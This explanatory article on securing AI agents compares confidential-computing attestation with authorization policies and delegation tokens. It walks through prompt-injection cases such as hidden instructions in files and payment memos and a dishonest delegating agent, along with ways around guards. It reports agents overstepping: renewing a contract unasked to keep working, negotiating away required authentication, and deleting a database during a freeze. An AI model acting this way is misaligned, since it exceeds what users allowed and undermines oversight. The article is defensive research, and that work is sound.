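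Without policies, each kind of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B, and no attack succeeded once policies were in place. Omega prompts the user to confirm each money transfer, so stopping those attacks depends on the user noticing that the amount is wrong.

The policies also helped the agents make the correct tool calls. GPT OSS 120B did so for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71.2% with a malicious instruction in its context, and 81% with both the instruction and the policy. The improvement came from the error messages, which let the model try again after the guard refused a call. The smallest of the three models fell from 76% to 18.3% under attack and recovered only to 27.3% with the policy, so stopping an attack often left the user's task undone.

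These results are weaker evidence about authorization in general than a score of zero suggests. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each attack scenario knowing what the attack would try to do, whereas an operator has to write policies before knowing that.

The results also provide almost no evidence about the hardware. The prototype lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and the evaluation also ran without the measured boot process. The policy tests did not simulate a malicious cloud provider trying to disable the guard. The experiment mainly shows that a guard with good rules works, and the same policy engine on an ordinary server would presumably have blocked the same calls. The case for the enclave rests on the design and on what SEV-SNP is known to do.

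#### What it costs, and what it assumes

Omega's performance figures are the stronger part of the evidence because they counter the objection that protecting every agent this way would take too much time and memory. Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time. Compared with running agents in separate confidential virtual machines, Omega started them 181 times faster, used about a tenth of the memory, and completed each turn in 5% to 20% less time. A turn took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, both without hardware protection.

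These figures leave out isolation between levels, which would raise them. Bodea and colleagues separately measured how long switching levels takes and estimated that it would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. If that estimate holds in a full implementation, overhead is not much of a reason to leave the guard unprotected.

Omega's threat model gives the attacker control of the cloud provider's software, including the hypervisor, network and storage. It assumes that the confidential computing hardware works correctly, and it excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as its measurement implies after Omega validates it, so Omega does not try to defend against later compromise. If an attacker takes over an approved tool server after validation, the agent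 can still send that server whatever the policy permits.

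## The case that authorization is a separate problem

Omega's guard stopped every attack in its tests because Bodea and colleagues had written rules with those attacks in mind. People who see authorization as a separate problem point to this dependence on written rules. They accept that a TEE can keep the host from tampering with a rule, but they argue that someone has to write the rule first, and that for much of what users ask of agents, nobody has written one or quite knows how to.

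Supporters of confidential computing have stated this view most fully. In a May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues recommend placing the parts of an agent that hold secrets and authority inside a TEE. But they conclude that TEEs are a "useful, but partial, defense" against threats from the infrastructure and are insufficient alone.

### Why agents differ from ordinary cloud services

Agents run in the same kinds of containers and hold the same kinds of credentials as microservices, the small programs that call one another over a network to make up an online service. Engineers have spent years securing microservices, but Forough and colleagues give four reasons why agents need something new.

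Data can steer an agent's control logic because the language model chooses the next tool call based on the data it reads. A document can therefore redirect the agent without anyone bypassing a login. In a microservice, developers fix the logic in advance, and the data passing through cannot rewrite it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that engineers will ever fully fix prompt injection (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises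 designers to limit what the whole system can do, using deterministic safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgment.

The second reason is that an agent's authorization is implicit in language. A microservice checks each request against a fixed format and a scoped credential, whereas what an agent may do depends on the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. An attacker only has to change how the model interprets that text. Forough and colleagues conclude that the problem has moved from access control to "semantic integrity", which isolation and attestation cannot directly establish.

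This is partly a result of how people currently build agents, and they could build them differently. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness, the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls, stores the agent's permissions outside the conversation. The harness treats the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted, and anything from the code repository or a command's output as untrusted. Since the model reads both kinds of text, the harness treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against the stored permissions. Malicious text can then change which tool calls the model makes, but not which ones the harness allows. This design doesn't require a TEE, but somebody has to turn the user's wishes into stored permissions, which is easy for "don't touch the production server" and hard for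 "summary totals only".

Agents also accumulate state, including conversation histories, retrieved documents and cached results of the model's earlier computation, often with no clear limit. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer's program reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory. Of the four reasons, hardware can help most with this one, since a TEE can hide stored state from the host. But a TEE does not remove false information from that state, so if an attacker gets a false "fact" into an agent's long-term memory, the TEE will protect it along with everything else.

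Finally, delegation does not preserve the user's intent, because agents mostly pass it on as text. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism for proving that the last action in a chain of delegations stayed within what the user allowed the first agent to delegate.

### Which attackers a TEE helps against

Forough and colleagues rank four classes of attacker from weakest to strongest, mainly by how much of the system each one controls.

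| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What a TEE helps guarantee | What a TEE does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Plant text that the agent will read, and watch the agent's visible behavior | Data inside the TEE stays hidden from the infrastructure | That the agent resists malicious text or refuses an unsafe plan |
| Compromised co-tenant | Run a program on the same machine and look for clues in timing, caches or leftover GPU data | Stronger isolation than ordinary virtual machines offer, with partial protection against direct reading of memory | That nothing leaks through timing or shared hardware |
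| Malicious infrastructure operator | Control the hypervisor, scheduling, storage and unprotected connections | Confidential inputs, models and memory; unaltered code; partial protection for tool calls and messages | Truthful outside services, continued operation, protection from a rollback to older state, or control of data that has left |
| Compromised agent | Give other agents false information, forge or replay messages, abuse delegated tasks | Verified identities and authenticated channels between agents that attest to each other | That a verified agent is honest, or that trust in one agent extends to the agents it trusts |

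Designers built TEEs mainly to defeat the infrastructure operator, and the guarantees are strongest against that attacker. TEEs protect least against the external attacker, who controls no privileged software and so ranks as the weakest. Ranking attackers by privilege makes sense for attacks on a machine, but an attacker may need no privileges to misuse an agent's authority, because the agent already has them.

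*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. An agent there inherits its user's login and file permissions, so if the user belongs to three projects, the agent can read the data of all three. A hidden instruction in the header of a shared astronomy file could lead the agent to copy sensitive data into its encrypted requests to the language model's provider. The paper calls this a "hijacked authorized agent". The requests are normal traffic, and the cluster cannot read their contents. The agent also passes both authentication and authorization checks, because the login is genuine and the user is allowed to read those files.

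They assume that the attacker starts without administrator access and that the defender controls the job scheduler and the monitoring software. This is nearly the reverse of the usual TEE threat model, which treats the administrator as the main suspected attacker. A co-tenant also doesn't need to exploit subtle hardware leaks, because jobs from different users may share a temporary folder, where an attacker can leave a file for another user's agent to read.

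Despite the paper's title, Li and colleagues propose software monitoring, not the hardware attestation described earlier. A program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central service, which compares it with a profile of allowed files, network destinations, tools and data volumes. Another component can then slow, suspend or kill the job. The system detected all four kinds of attack they implemented, but the declared limits alone reached only 75% detection. Adding a layer of known attack patterns raised it to 100%. Li and colleagues write that hijacked agents "inevitably" violate their limits. That seems too strong, because the agent in the invoice example used only permitted tools and files and wrote only to the permitted auditor.

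### The faithful-execution argument

If an agent has a bad specification or an unsafe goal, Forough and colleagues write, a TEE "will faithfully execute that flawed behavior". Together with their remarks on prompt injection, this gives a short argument:

1. A TEE runs the code it has measured and keeps the host from altering it.
2. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or followed a hidden instruction, is still the measured code.
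3. Such an agent can make harmful calls that its permissions allow.
4. Therefore the TEE carries out those harmful calls as faithfully as it carries out any others.

#### Does a TEE run its code faithfully?

Forough and colleagues list four assumptions behind this claim. The hardware and its attestation must work as specified, the measured code must be the code the customer meant to trust, standard cryptography must hold, and the verifier must check the evidence properly before releasing secrets. Any of these could fail, but a failure would only make the authorization problem worse, for example by letting the host steal credentials again. Disputing the claim therefore doesn't help a defender of TEEs.

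#### Is a misled agent still the measured code?

The measurement covers what the TEE loaded at launch, so it doesn't detect prompt injection, which changes the model's input. An attestation can also include a hash of the input, as Omega's does for the user's input. The hash can confirm which text the agent received, but not whether that text contained an attacker's instructions.

Forough and colleagues argue that even if an operator accepts text only from attested sources, verifying a source's identity does not show that its text is truthful. For example, a genuine, unmodified mail server will still deliver a malicious email.

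The premise has an exception for agents that write and run programs, as many do. A hidden instruction might lead such an agent to install new code, but the attack fails if the software inside the TEE blocks unmeasured code. So the premise holds for attacks that work only through the model's choice of tool calls, and a strict enough TEE could stop some of the others.

#### Are the harmful calls really permitted?

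The argument depends mostly on what "permitted" means. It can mean that the agent's credential works, that the guard's rules let the call through, or that the user allowed it. A harmful call often passes both the credential check and the guard even though the user never allowed it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its own work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Conventional software would have stopped because renewal was outside its rules, and an employee would have asked a manager. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

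Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates the different senses of permission more formally. His AttestMCP system protects tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol. Forough and colleagues class AttestMCP as TEE-backed, but the version in his thesis uses only software and a secret key. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system fixes a table of permissions, P. Each entry (s, t, a) names a session, a tool and the arguments allowed for that tool.
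2. Each tool call carries a signature, σ = HMAC(K, s ‖ t ‖ hash(args)). HMAC is a standard way to compute a tamper-evident code from a message and a secret key, K. The symbol ‖ means that the system joins the items together.
3. The system recomputes σ and rejects the call if the two values differ.
4. It looks for the session and tool in P, and rejects the call if it finds no entry.
5. It executes the call only if the arguments are among those that a allows.

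When a hidden instruction triggers a call, the call still comes from the genuine client, so it gets a valid signature. Maloyan writes that the signature confirms a message's source and integrity "but not the intent of the call". Only the table limits such a call, and it can because nothing the agent reads later can add an entry. Even then, if an attacker gets the agent to misuse an allowed tool with allowed arguments, the call passes every check. Together, AttestMCP and several other defenses cut the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios.

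Like the signature, hardware attestation establishes only where a call came from, so the rules must determine whether to allow it. Better rules can forbid harmful calls that were previously permitted. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that information an agent finds during a task may supply facts and identifiers the task needs, but may not add operations, recipients or permissions that the user did not authorize. This would stop a vendor's note from adding a stranger as a recipient. In the invoice example, though, the user had authorized both the email and the auditor, so the guard would also have to check what was in the attachment.

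It is therefore true that a TEE does not help decide which calls are right, but this conclusion is easy to overstate. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise, and whether that authority has limits. The answer is the same on an ordinary server as in a TEE if the host is honest, but it may differ if the host is dishonest, because the host could remove the limits. The faithful-execution argument therefore does not weaken the case for protecting the guard.

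### What lies outside the protection

A TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. This limitation matters more for agents than for, say, a program that analyzes medical records and returns an encrypted result to one hospital, because a large part of an agent's job is sending things to other systems. Forough and colleagues write that once an agent has emailed a file or passed a query to an outside service, any protection against misuse has to come from access control, sandboxing, protocol design and the application's own policies.

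They list six matters that confidential computing does not solve:

- An agent may have unsafe goals or a poor specification.
- A verified source may supply false or malicious content.
- The infrastructure operator may slow the agent down or switch it off.
- Secrets may leak through timing, caches and other side channels.
- Somebody may have poisoned the model or planted a backdoor in its software before the TEE measured it, in which case it attests correctly.
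- Others may misuse data after the agent releases it.

Availability and side-channel problems limit how well a TEE can protect a computation. Unsafe goals, malicious content and released data directly concern authorization, and better hardware would not obviously help with any of them.

Their research agenda also suggests that authorization is a separate problem. They call for attestation that covers whole chains of agents, TEE protection for the databases that store agents' long-term memory, and communication protocols with built-in attestation. They also want studies of side channels in text generation, better measurements of GPU performance, and standard evidence for regulators. Attestation of agent chains comes closest to authorization, because it is meant to capture the scope of each delegation. But researchers could complete all of this work and still have no way to tell whether an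 email satisfies "summary totals only".

Vendors describe similar limits. NVIDIA says that attestation ensures verified software is running but does not prevent vulnerabilities in that software. It also places network connections between applications outside the boundary of its confidential containers, so applications must set up their own secure channels. OpenAI does not discuss TEEs but makes a similar point about credentials: "A runtime credential is not task authority". Tying the credential to attested code would make it much harder to steal, but the agent that rightfully holds it could still use it for an unauthorized task, such as renewing a subscription.

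### The reply from the hardware side

Advocates of trusted hardware mostly accept all this and say that operators should combine both kinds of control. In *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), the slides for a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, Khandavilli writes that hardware attestation cannot replace application-level policy and that "the goal is composition, not competition."

In an appendix to the slides, Khandavilli concedes that attestation does not stop a genuine, attested agent from falling for a prompt injection. Khandavilli proposes that the TEE enforce a deterministic policy that applies to the agent's attested identity, so that a tricked agent "still can't exceed its scope". This is consistent with the faithful-execution argument, as long as the scope matches what the user wanted.

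He goes further in his main slides. He describes a payments agent in a TEE and says that its design would make one recent attack "impossible". In that attack, a hidden instruction in the memo of a €0.01 transfer hijacked a bank's agent. His reason is that the path by which text reaches the agent is "attested and sealed". This does not follow, because a sealed path stops the host from changing the memo but still delivers the attacker's words intact. The policy in his appendix might well block the payment requested in the memo, but that protection would come from the policy rather than the sealed path.

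Authorization guidance also supports combining controls. OpenAI tells companies to verify the agent and its runtime when work begins, then tie the task to the person who requested it and a permitted scope. A TEE could provide much of that initial verification. Which control to improve first depends on the operator. A company that runs agents on its own servers and trusts its administrators would probably gain more from narrower permissions. A TEE might help more if the company rents servers and already has a simple policy, such as a spending limit.

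### Common ground and open disagreements

Both camps accept the following:

- On an ordinary server, the infrastructure operator can read an agent's credentials and tamper with its guard, and software alone cannot reliably prevent this.
- A working TEE prevents direct reading and tampering by the host, and attestation lets a key service withhold secrets from code that nobody has approved.
- Neither isolation nor attestation determines whether a tool call is what the user allowed, and malicious text can mislead an attested agent.
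- An agent therefore needs enforced rules about its actions, and the agent must not be able to change them.
- A TEE does not control data after the agent has sent it elsewhere.

Khandavilli disagrees with Forough and colleagues about the value of proving that a guard ran. Khandavilli treats the lack of hardware evidence as the central failure of current agent security. Forough and colleagues value the same evidence but warn that it doesn't show the guard is correct. If a guard's rules are poor, a customer with perfect proof that it ran them still learns little about whether the agent behaved properly.

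People also disagree about whether guards can catch harmful sequences of actions. A guard can keep a tricked agent within its scope only if somebody can write that scope down and the guard can check it. OpenAI lists approved capabilities that "combine into an unintended business effect" among the failures companies should test for. A guard that checks only individual actions may miss this failure.

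The camps also assume different attackers. Bursell starts with administrators who can steal an agent's keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium told NIST that threats had already shifted from prompt injection to more complex ones, including "agent scheming" and the theft of an agent's stored state. David C, by contrast, expects prompt injection to remain a risk that no product can remove. Some of the hardware side's own examples fit his concern better. At the summit the Consortium reported on, an AMD speaker opened with a case in which the agent itself did the damage, by deleting a commercial database during a code freeze.

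The last question is how far the hardware can be trusted. Khandavilli acknowledges successful attacks on TEEs but argues that they lead to a published flaw, a patch and a new attestation, whereas a stolen token often goes unnoticed until the breach. This assumes that whoever finds the flaw publishes it. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* cites an attack that used a $1,000 device to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, and notes that cloud providers have physical access to every server they run. If this is right, the hardware may be least dependable against a determined infrastructure operator, which is the attacker its designers most wanted to stop.

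## What attestation proves about a guard, a tool or another agent

Khandavilli disagrees with Forough and colleagues about what a stranger can conclude from an attestation report on a guard. Jin and colleagues built a system called proof-of-guardrail that produces such reports, and also measured how good the guards were.

### Proof that a guard ran

Proof-of-guardrail is for people who use an agent that somebody else runs, such as a bot on a messaging service. The developer may advertise that a well-known guard screens everything the bot does, but users can't check whether the developer skipped or altered the guard. Publishing the whole agent would let them check, but developers treat their prompts and settings as trade secrets. An auditor could inspect the agent instead, but users on different platforms may not all trust the same one.

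Jin and colleagues therefore split the software into a public wrapper program, which contains an open-source guard and its settings, and the developer's private agent. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch, and the wrapper then loads the agent as the secret input in the attestation procedure described earlier. The measurement covers the guard but not the agent, so users can verify the guard without seeing the developer's prompts.

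This works only if the agent cannot get around the wrapper. The test ran OpenClaw inside an AWS Nitro enclave, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model outside the enclave. A script in the wrapper isolated the enclave's network, started a proxy server and made that proxy OpenClaw's only route to a language model. Every input, tool call and output passed through the proxy, so it could apply the guard to each one.

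In the tampering tests described earlier, verification caught every change to the guard's code, the signed document or the response. Jin and colleagues think that the added delay is acceptable in a chatbot and that the higher server price can be worth paying where users have little reason to trust developers.

The guards did much worse than the attestation. One was Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. On a set of chat messages, it flagged 54% of the unsafe ones (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe (its precision). Any of the unsafe messages it missed could have come with a valid proof that the guard had run. The other guard, a fact-checker called Loki, caught 81% of false statements but rejected 39% of true ones.

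Llama Guard's precision and recall imply that about 22% of all the messages were unsafe. Of the messages it labeled safe, 13% were unsafe. So, as a rough estimate, a user with proof that the guard had passed a message could lower their estimate of the risk from about 22% to 13%. The remaining risk comes from the guard's mistakes, and better attestation would not reduce it.

A malicious developer can beat these averages by practicing on a private copy of the guard until some harmful answer gets through. This is possible because the guard's code must be public for users to verify it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They therefore write that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

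Neither of the tested guards decides whether an agent may send a file or make a payment. A guard for those decisions can often use fixed rules, which suit attestation better. If the attested code refuses every payment above $500 and has no bugs, proof that it approved a payment shows that the payment was within the limit, but not that it went to the right supplier.

### Four claims about a guard

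A company that shows customers an attestation report for its guard might be making any of four claims:

1. This code ran in a TEE.
2. The code had loaded this policy.
3. The code applied the policy to every tool call.
4. The policy was the right one for the task.

Attestation directly supports the claim that particular code ran, provided that the hardware is sound, the signature is valid and the measurement matches one that somebody trustworthy computed from the source code. Linking that code to a particular answer takes more care. When Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw as a Telegram bot, the attestation covered the bot's response but not the user's question, so in principle a developer could take a genuine "No, that is too risky" from one conversation and present it as the answer to a different question.

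**The code had loaded this policy.** Whether attestation can prove this depends on where the policy is stored. Proof-of-guardrail includes the guard's settings in the measured wrapper, so changing a setting changes the measurement. If an operator instead sends the rules to the guard after launch, a strict guard and a lax one can have the same measurement. Omega avoids this by measuring the user's policy separately for each task. Part of a policy may also be outside the TEE. The wrapper in the OpenClaw test sent messages to Llama Guard through an outside service, so attestation could show which service the code was written to call, but not which model the service ran. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

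**Attestation does not directly prove that the guard applied the policy to every tool call.** A customer has to infer this from the source code, by confirming that every call goes through the guard and that the agent has no other route, such as a second copy of its mail token on another machine. The inference is harder when the agent is unmeasured. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave could bypass the guard, for instance by sending text straight to the part of the wrapper that requests attestations and getting a signed document for a response that the guard never checked. They suggest letting developers load only material that cannot execute, such as prompts. Customers also need a way to notice missing records, because a valid proof for one call does not show whether the guard checked another call that came without a proof.

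Attestation cannot show that the policy was the right one. Most users will never read a guard's code, so Jin and colleagues hope that researchers will agree on which open-source guards are best practice by testing them on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. That could work for a filter on toxic content, where many people want roughly the same thing. But an instruction such as "summary totals only" applies to one user and one task, so no community will have reviewed it. Attestation can still help a little by showing the user which policy will apply while there is time to object.

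Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, similarly distinguish attesting an agent's "substrate" (its code and the machine it runs on) from attesting its behavior. They argue that attesting the code of a program whose steps are fixed in advance effectively attests its behavior. A language model chooses its steps as it goes, so the same measured agent may do quite different things. This is a good reason to attest a rule-based guard even where a customer would learn little from attesting the agent.

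### Attesting a tool server

An agent also relies on the servers that provide its tools, and several proposals would have those servers prove something about themselves before the agent connects. In these proposals, "attestation" does not always refer to hardware.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found three weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol. A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server can also send text to the agent's language model labeled as if the user had written it, and none of the three applications they examined showed users the difference between this text and their own. Finally, output from one server can influence what the agent asks another server to do.

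The proposed remedy is AttestMCP, which the previous section described as a table of permissions and signed messages. This version also requires each server to have a certificate listing its capabilities. An authority, such as the company behind a coding tool, issues the certificate after checking who controls the server's web domain or software package. Nobody measures the server's code, so an operator could replace the software and keep the certificate. A hardware measurement, by contrast, would change with the software.

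In tests, AttestMCP helped most against attacks that spread from one server to another, cutting their success rate from 61.3% to 8.7%. The main protection against these attacks is an authorization control, a rule that the user must approve any flow of data between servers.

The 8.7% figure may partly reflect a stricter setting than the one AttestMCP is supposed to use. In a separate comparison, Maloyan and Namiot got the same figure by banning all flows between servers, which also cut task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user instead, but when the user was asked each time, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. The tests also assumed that users read every approval request carefully.

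A properly certified server can still deliver malicious content, and Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded to instructions in material that the agent had retrieved legitimately. Hardware attestation of the server would detect replaced software but would not prevent these attacks. Forough and colleagues also found no standard way for an agent to check that a tool server runs in an attested enclave. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish a signed document at a fixed web address and that an agent's host verify it before connecting. Public servers do not yet publish such documents, so for now the host relies on a locally signed substitute.

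Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest, as a speculative direction for research, attesting an agent's tools as part of the agent. If the agent has a fixed set of tools for a session, its TEE could include them all in the initial measurement. A service dealing with the agent could then verify that nobody had altered the tools since a reviewer signed them, and that the agent had no others. The measurement would not show whether the tools suited the task or whether the reviewer had missed a flaw.

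### Attesting another agent

Omega gives each agent an attested identity, a cryptographic summary of its whole software configuration, and includes it in messages between agents. An agent can keep a list of approved models and tools and refuse to work with agents that use others. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that belong to different organizations. Its experiments separate the effect of checking an agent's configuration from that of checking its actions.

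In ATI, a guard outside the language model makes four kinds of check. It verifies that a request carries a valid signature, that a recognized organization issued the agent's certificate, and that the agent's model, tools and standing instructions match an approved version. It then applies policy rules to each tool call. ATI also keeps a signed log. Nguyen and Husain simulated attacks with five language models, adding one kind of check at a time, and had a panel of models judge whether each attack was stopped. The table gives the percentage stopped for six of the 14 attacks.

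| Attack | No checks | Identity, certificate and configuration checks | Policy rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the agent's model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Somebody replaces a tool | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| One organization tells another to change its own records | 15 | 16 | 71 |
| Somebody resubmits a completed transaction | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| A document contains a hidden instruction | 51 | 52 | 52 |
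| A request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 29 | 32 |

Checking the configuration stopped every attempt to alter the agent but did almost nothing to stop improper requests from an unaltered one. In one run, an agent at the first organization told an agent at the second to mark a student as having graduated. The request passed every identity and configuration check, but a rule against one organization causing writes to another's records blocked it. That rule worked only when the agent called the database's write function, which helps explain why the figure reached 71% and not 100%.

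Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, or from 40% to 80% for the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain tested at every stage. These results provide little evidence about hardware attestation, because the simulation ran all the organizations in a single process and checked configurations by comparing values within it, without a signed report or a TEE. It also checked only the first agent that a request reached.

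Nguyen and Husain have separately released a software package in which the calling agent sends a signed report of its configuration. The agent's own host produces that report, so a compromised host could falsify it. A TEE would help because its hardware would sign the measurement, which the host could not forge.

An agent's language model should not be in charge of these checks. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed that only one of them would be authenticated, although their policy required both to be. The researchers concluded that the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

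### Why a chain of attested agents can exceed the user's grant

When one agent delegates to another, the recipient needs to know who is calling and what authority the caller received. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a test of this with three delegations. A reimbursement program gives a task to a Patient Agent, which passes it to a Hospital Agent, which passes it to an Insurance Agent. The test used synthetic data and ordinary software without TEEs.

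The Patient Agent writes an authorization that sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the treatment and the permitted action. It attaches a record containing a hash of the authorization and the delegation path. It protects this record with an HMAC, a tamper-evident code that AttestMCP also uses. All the agents that create or check these records share the HMAC's secret key. Each agent also signs its own requests with a private key that no other agent has.

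The system rejected 14 of 15 simulated attacks, including altered amounts, impersonated senders and replayed requests. The exception came from a separate test of the delegation path check, in which Donno and colleagues added the power to approve reimbursements to what the Patient Agent had delegated to the Hospital Agent. The check accepted this change because it verifies only that the right agents appear in the right order.

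They then made the Hospital Agent dishonest. The original authorization allowed a payment of up to €120.

1. The Hospital Agent changed the maximum to €9,000 and computed a new hash of the authorization.
2. It added its own legitimate entry to the delegation path and used the shared key to compute a new HMAC.
3. It signed a request to the Insurance Agent with its own private key.

The request passed every check. The signature correctly identified the Hospital Agent as the caller, and the HMAC was valid because the Hospital Agent had the key needed to make one.

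Suppose all three agents ran in TEEs and attested to one another. If somebody had rewritten the Hospital Agent to inflate claims, its measurement would be different and the Insurance Agent could refuse the request. But the reviewed version of the Hospital Agent might let its language model fill in the amount, and a hidden instruction in a medical record might lead the model to enter €9,000. Each agent would be running the code it was supposed to run, but the claim would still be 75 times what the patient had allowed.

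The missing condition is easy to write down. Let G₀ be what the user granted, and let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the authority passed on at each delegation. The final action, a, stays within the user's grant if

a ∈ G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀.

Here ∈ means that the authority covers the action, and ⊆ means that one authority is no wider than the next. Attesting each agent shows which code handled each delegation. This implies that authority never widened only when the code compares the authority an agent received with the authority it passes on, and refuses to pass on more. Attestation is then quite valuable, because the Insurance Agent can rely on comparisons made by other organizations' software.

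Forough and colleagues point out that current attestation mostly involves one verifier checking one enclave. If agent A has verified agent B, and B has verified agent C, the user still needs to know what B checked and whether B had authority to vouch for C. The researchers know of no complete method for combining such evidence along with the scope of each delegation.

A digital signature could prevent part of the Hospital Agent's fraud more simply, without trusted hardware. The patient's side could sign the authorization with a private key, and the Insurance Agent could verify it with the matching public key. The Hospital Agent could then read the €120 limit but not forge a new one. Donno and colleagues call for this kind of delegation, together with a check that each step narrows authority.

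### What narrowing tokens add

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way for a program to trade one token for another. Before contacting the insurer, the Hospital Agent could send the token it had received to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and ask for a new one that covers only this claim. The new token can name both the patient and the agent acting for the patient. The server signs the new token, so the Hospital Agent cannot rewrite the token's limits.

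Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't guarantee it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the new token's scope depends on what the program requests, and the program may receive wider permissions than an agent earlier in the chain had. A token can also list the earlier agents, but the standard treats that list as informational only, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They have drafted rules for preserving and verifying the list. Their June 2026 draft describes six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses. The drafts address who took part, so a request for €9,000 could carry the same complete list of participants as a request for €120.

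Other designs build narrowing into the token. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent that delegates part of its authority creates and signs a child token. Software treats a child token with wider permissions than its parent as malformed. The recipient of a request checks every token in the chain, from the newest back to the original, confirming that each signature is valid, each step narrowed the authority and no token has been revoked. With a root token limited to €120, the Hospital Agent could issue a valid child token for €80 but not for €9,000, even if a hidden instruction had taken over its language model.

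*AIP* (2026), which proposes a token chain for agents, explains that in ordinary OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token, and every organization needs its own server. Letting the token's holder narrow it avoids contacting the server at each step. However, organizations must also agree on what permissions mean. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software often cannot tell whether one organization's "submit claim" is narrower than another's "request payment". As of April 2026, they found no production-ready standard that let every service in a long chain trace an action back to the person who authorized it.

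Narrowing also does not stop several agents from jointly exceeding a shared limit. Suppose a patient has €120 left in an annual allowance, and the Patient Agent gives the hospital and a pharmacy a token for €120 each. Each token is within the allowance, but together they permit €240. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes this point about any consumable right, since two agents may hold the same narrow permission when only one can use the last unit. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already spent.

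Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals broadly agree on preserving the delegation chain, narrowing authority at each step, tying that authority to a task and keeping evidence for auditors. The proposals have not settled how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for users to understand. A maximum payment is easy to describe because it is a number. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a harder case, in which an agent holds a token that permits it to read documents and send email. Both permissions may be as narrow as the job allows, yet the token does not forbid the agent from reading a confidential document and emailing its contents to an outsider.

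## Why permitted actions can add up to a violation

An agent may be allowed to read documents and send email, but not to email a confidential document. A guard can enforce this rule by remembering what the agent has read. Some policies can't be enforced this way, however much the guard remembers, because whether the agent broke the rule depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one part of an agent's authorization policy, building on older results about what a security monitor can enforce.

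### What a guard can enforce by watching one run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most hardware-based enforcement work this way, as does a guard on tool calls. Some guards return an error message and let the agent continue, but Schneider does not consider this materially different from stopping the program.

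An execution monitor has to judge each run by itself, because it has no information about other runs. It cannot allow a bad step in the hope that a later step will correct it, since the run might end first. When it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that every policy a monitor can enforce under these restrictions is a safety property, meaning a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run breaks such a rule, the beginning of that run is enough to prove it.

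Access control is a safety property because the bad thing it prohibits is a single forbidden operation. Rules about a program's past actions can be safety properties too. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor switches from a "no file read" state to a "file read" state when the program first reads a file, then blocks every message. This rule would have stopped the leak in the invoice example, but it would also have stopped the agent from sending the auditor the totals. A more precise rule would have to depend on which data went into the attachment. That is harder to build, but it still concerns only one run, so Schneider's result doesn't rule it out.

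His result does rule out exact enforcement of information-flow policies, which restrict what someone can infer from a program's behavior. Whether a public output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, but it will then also stop some harmless runs.

### Policies about sets of runs

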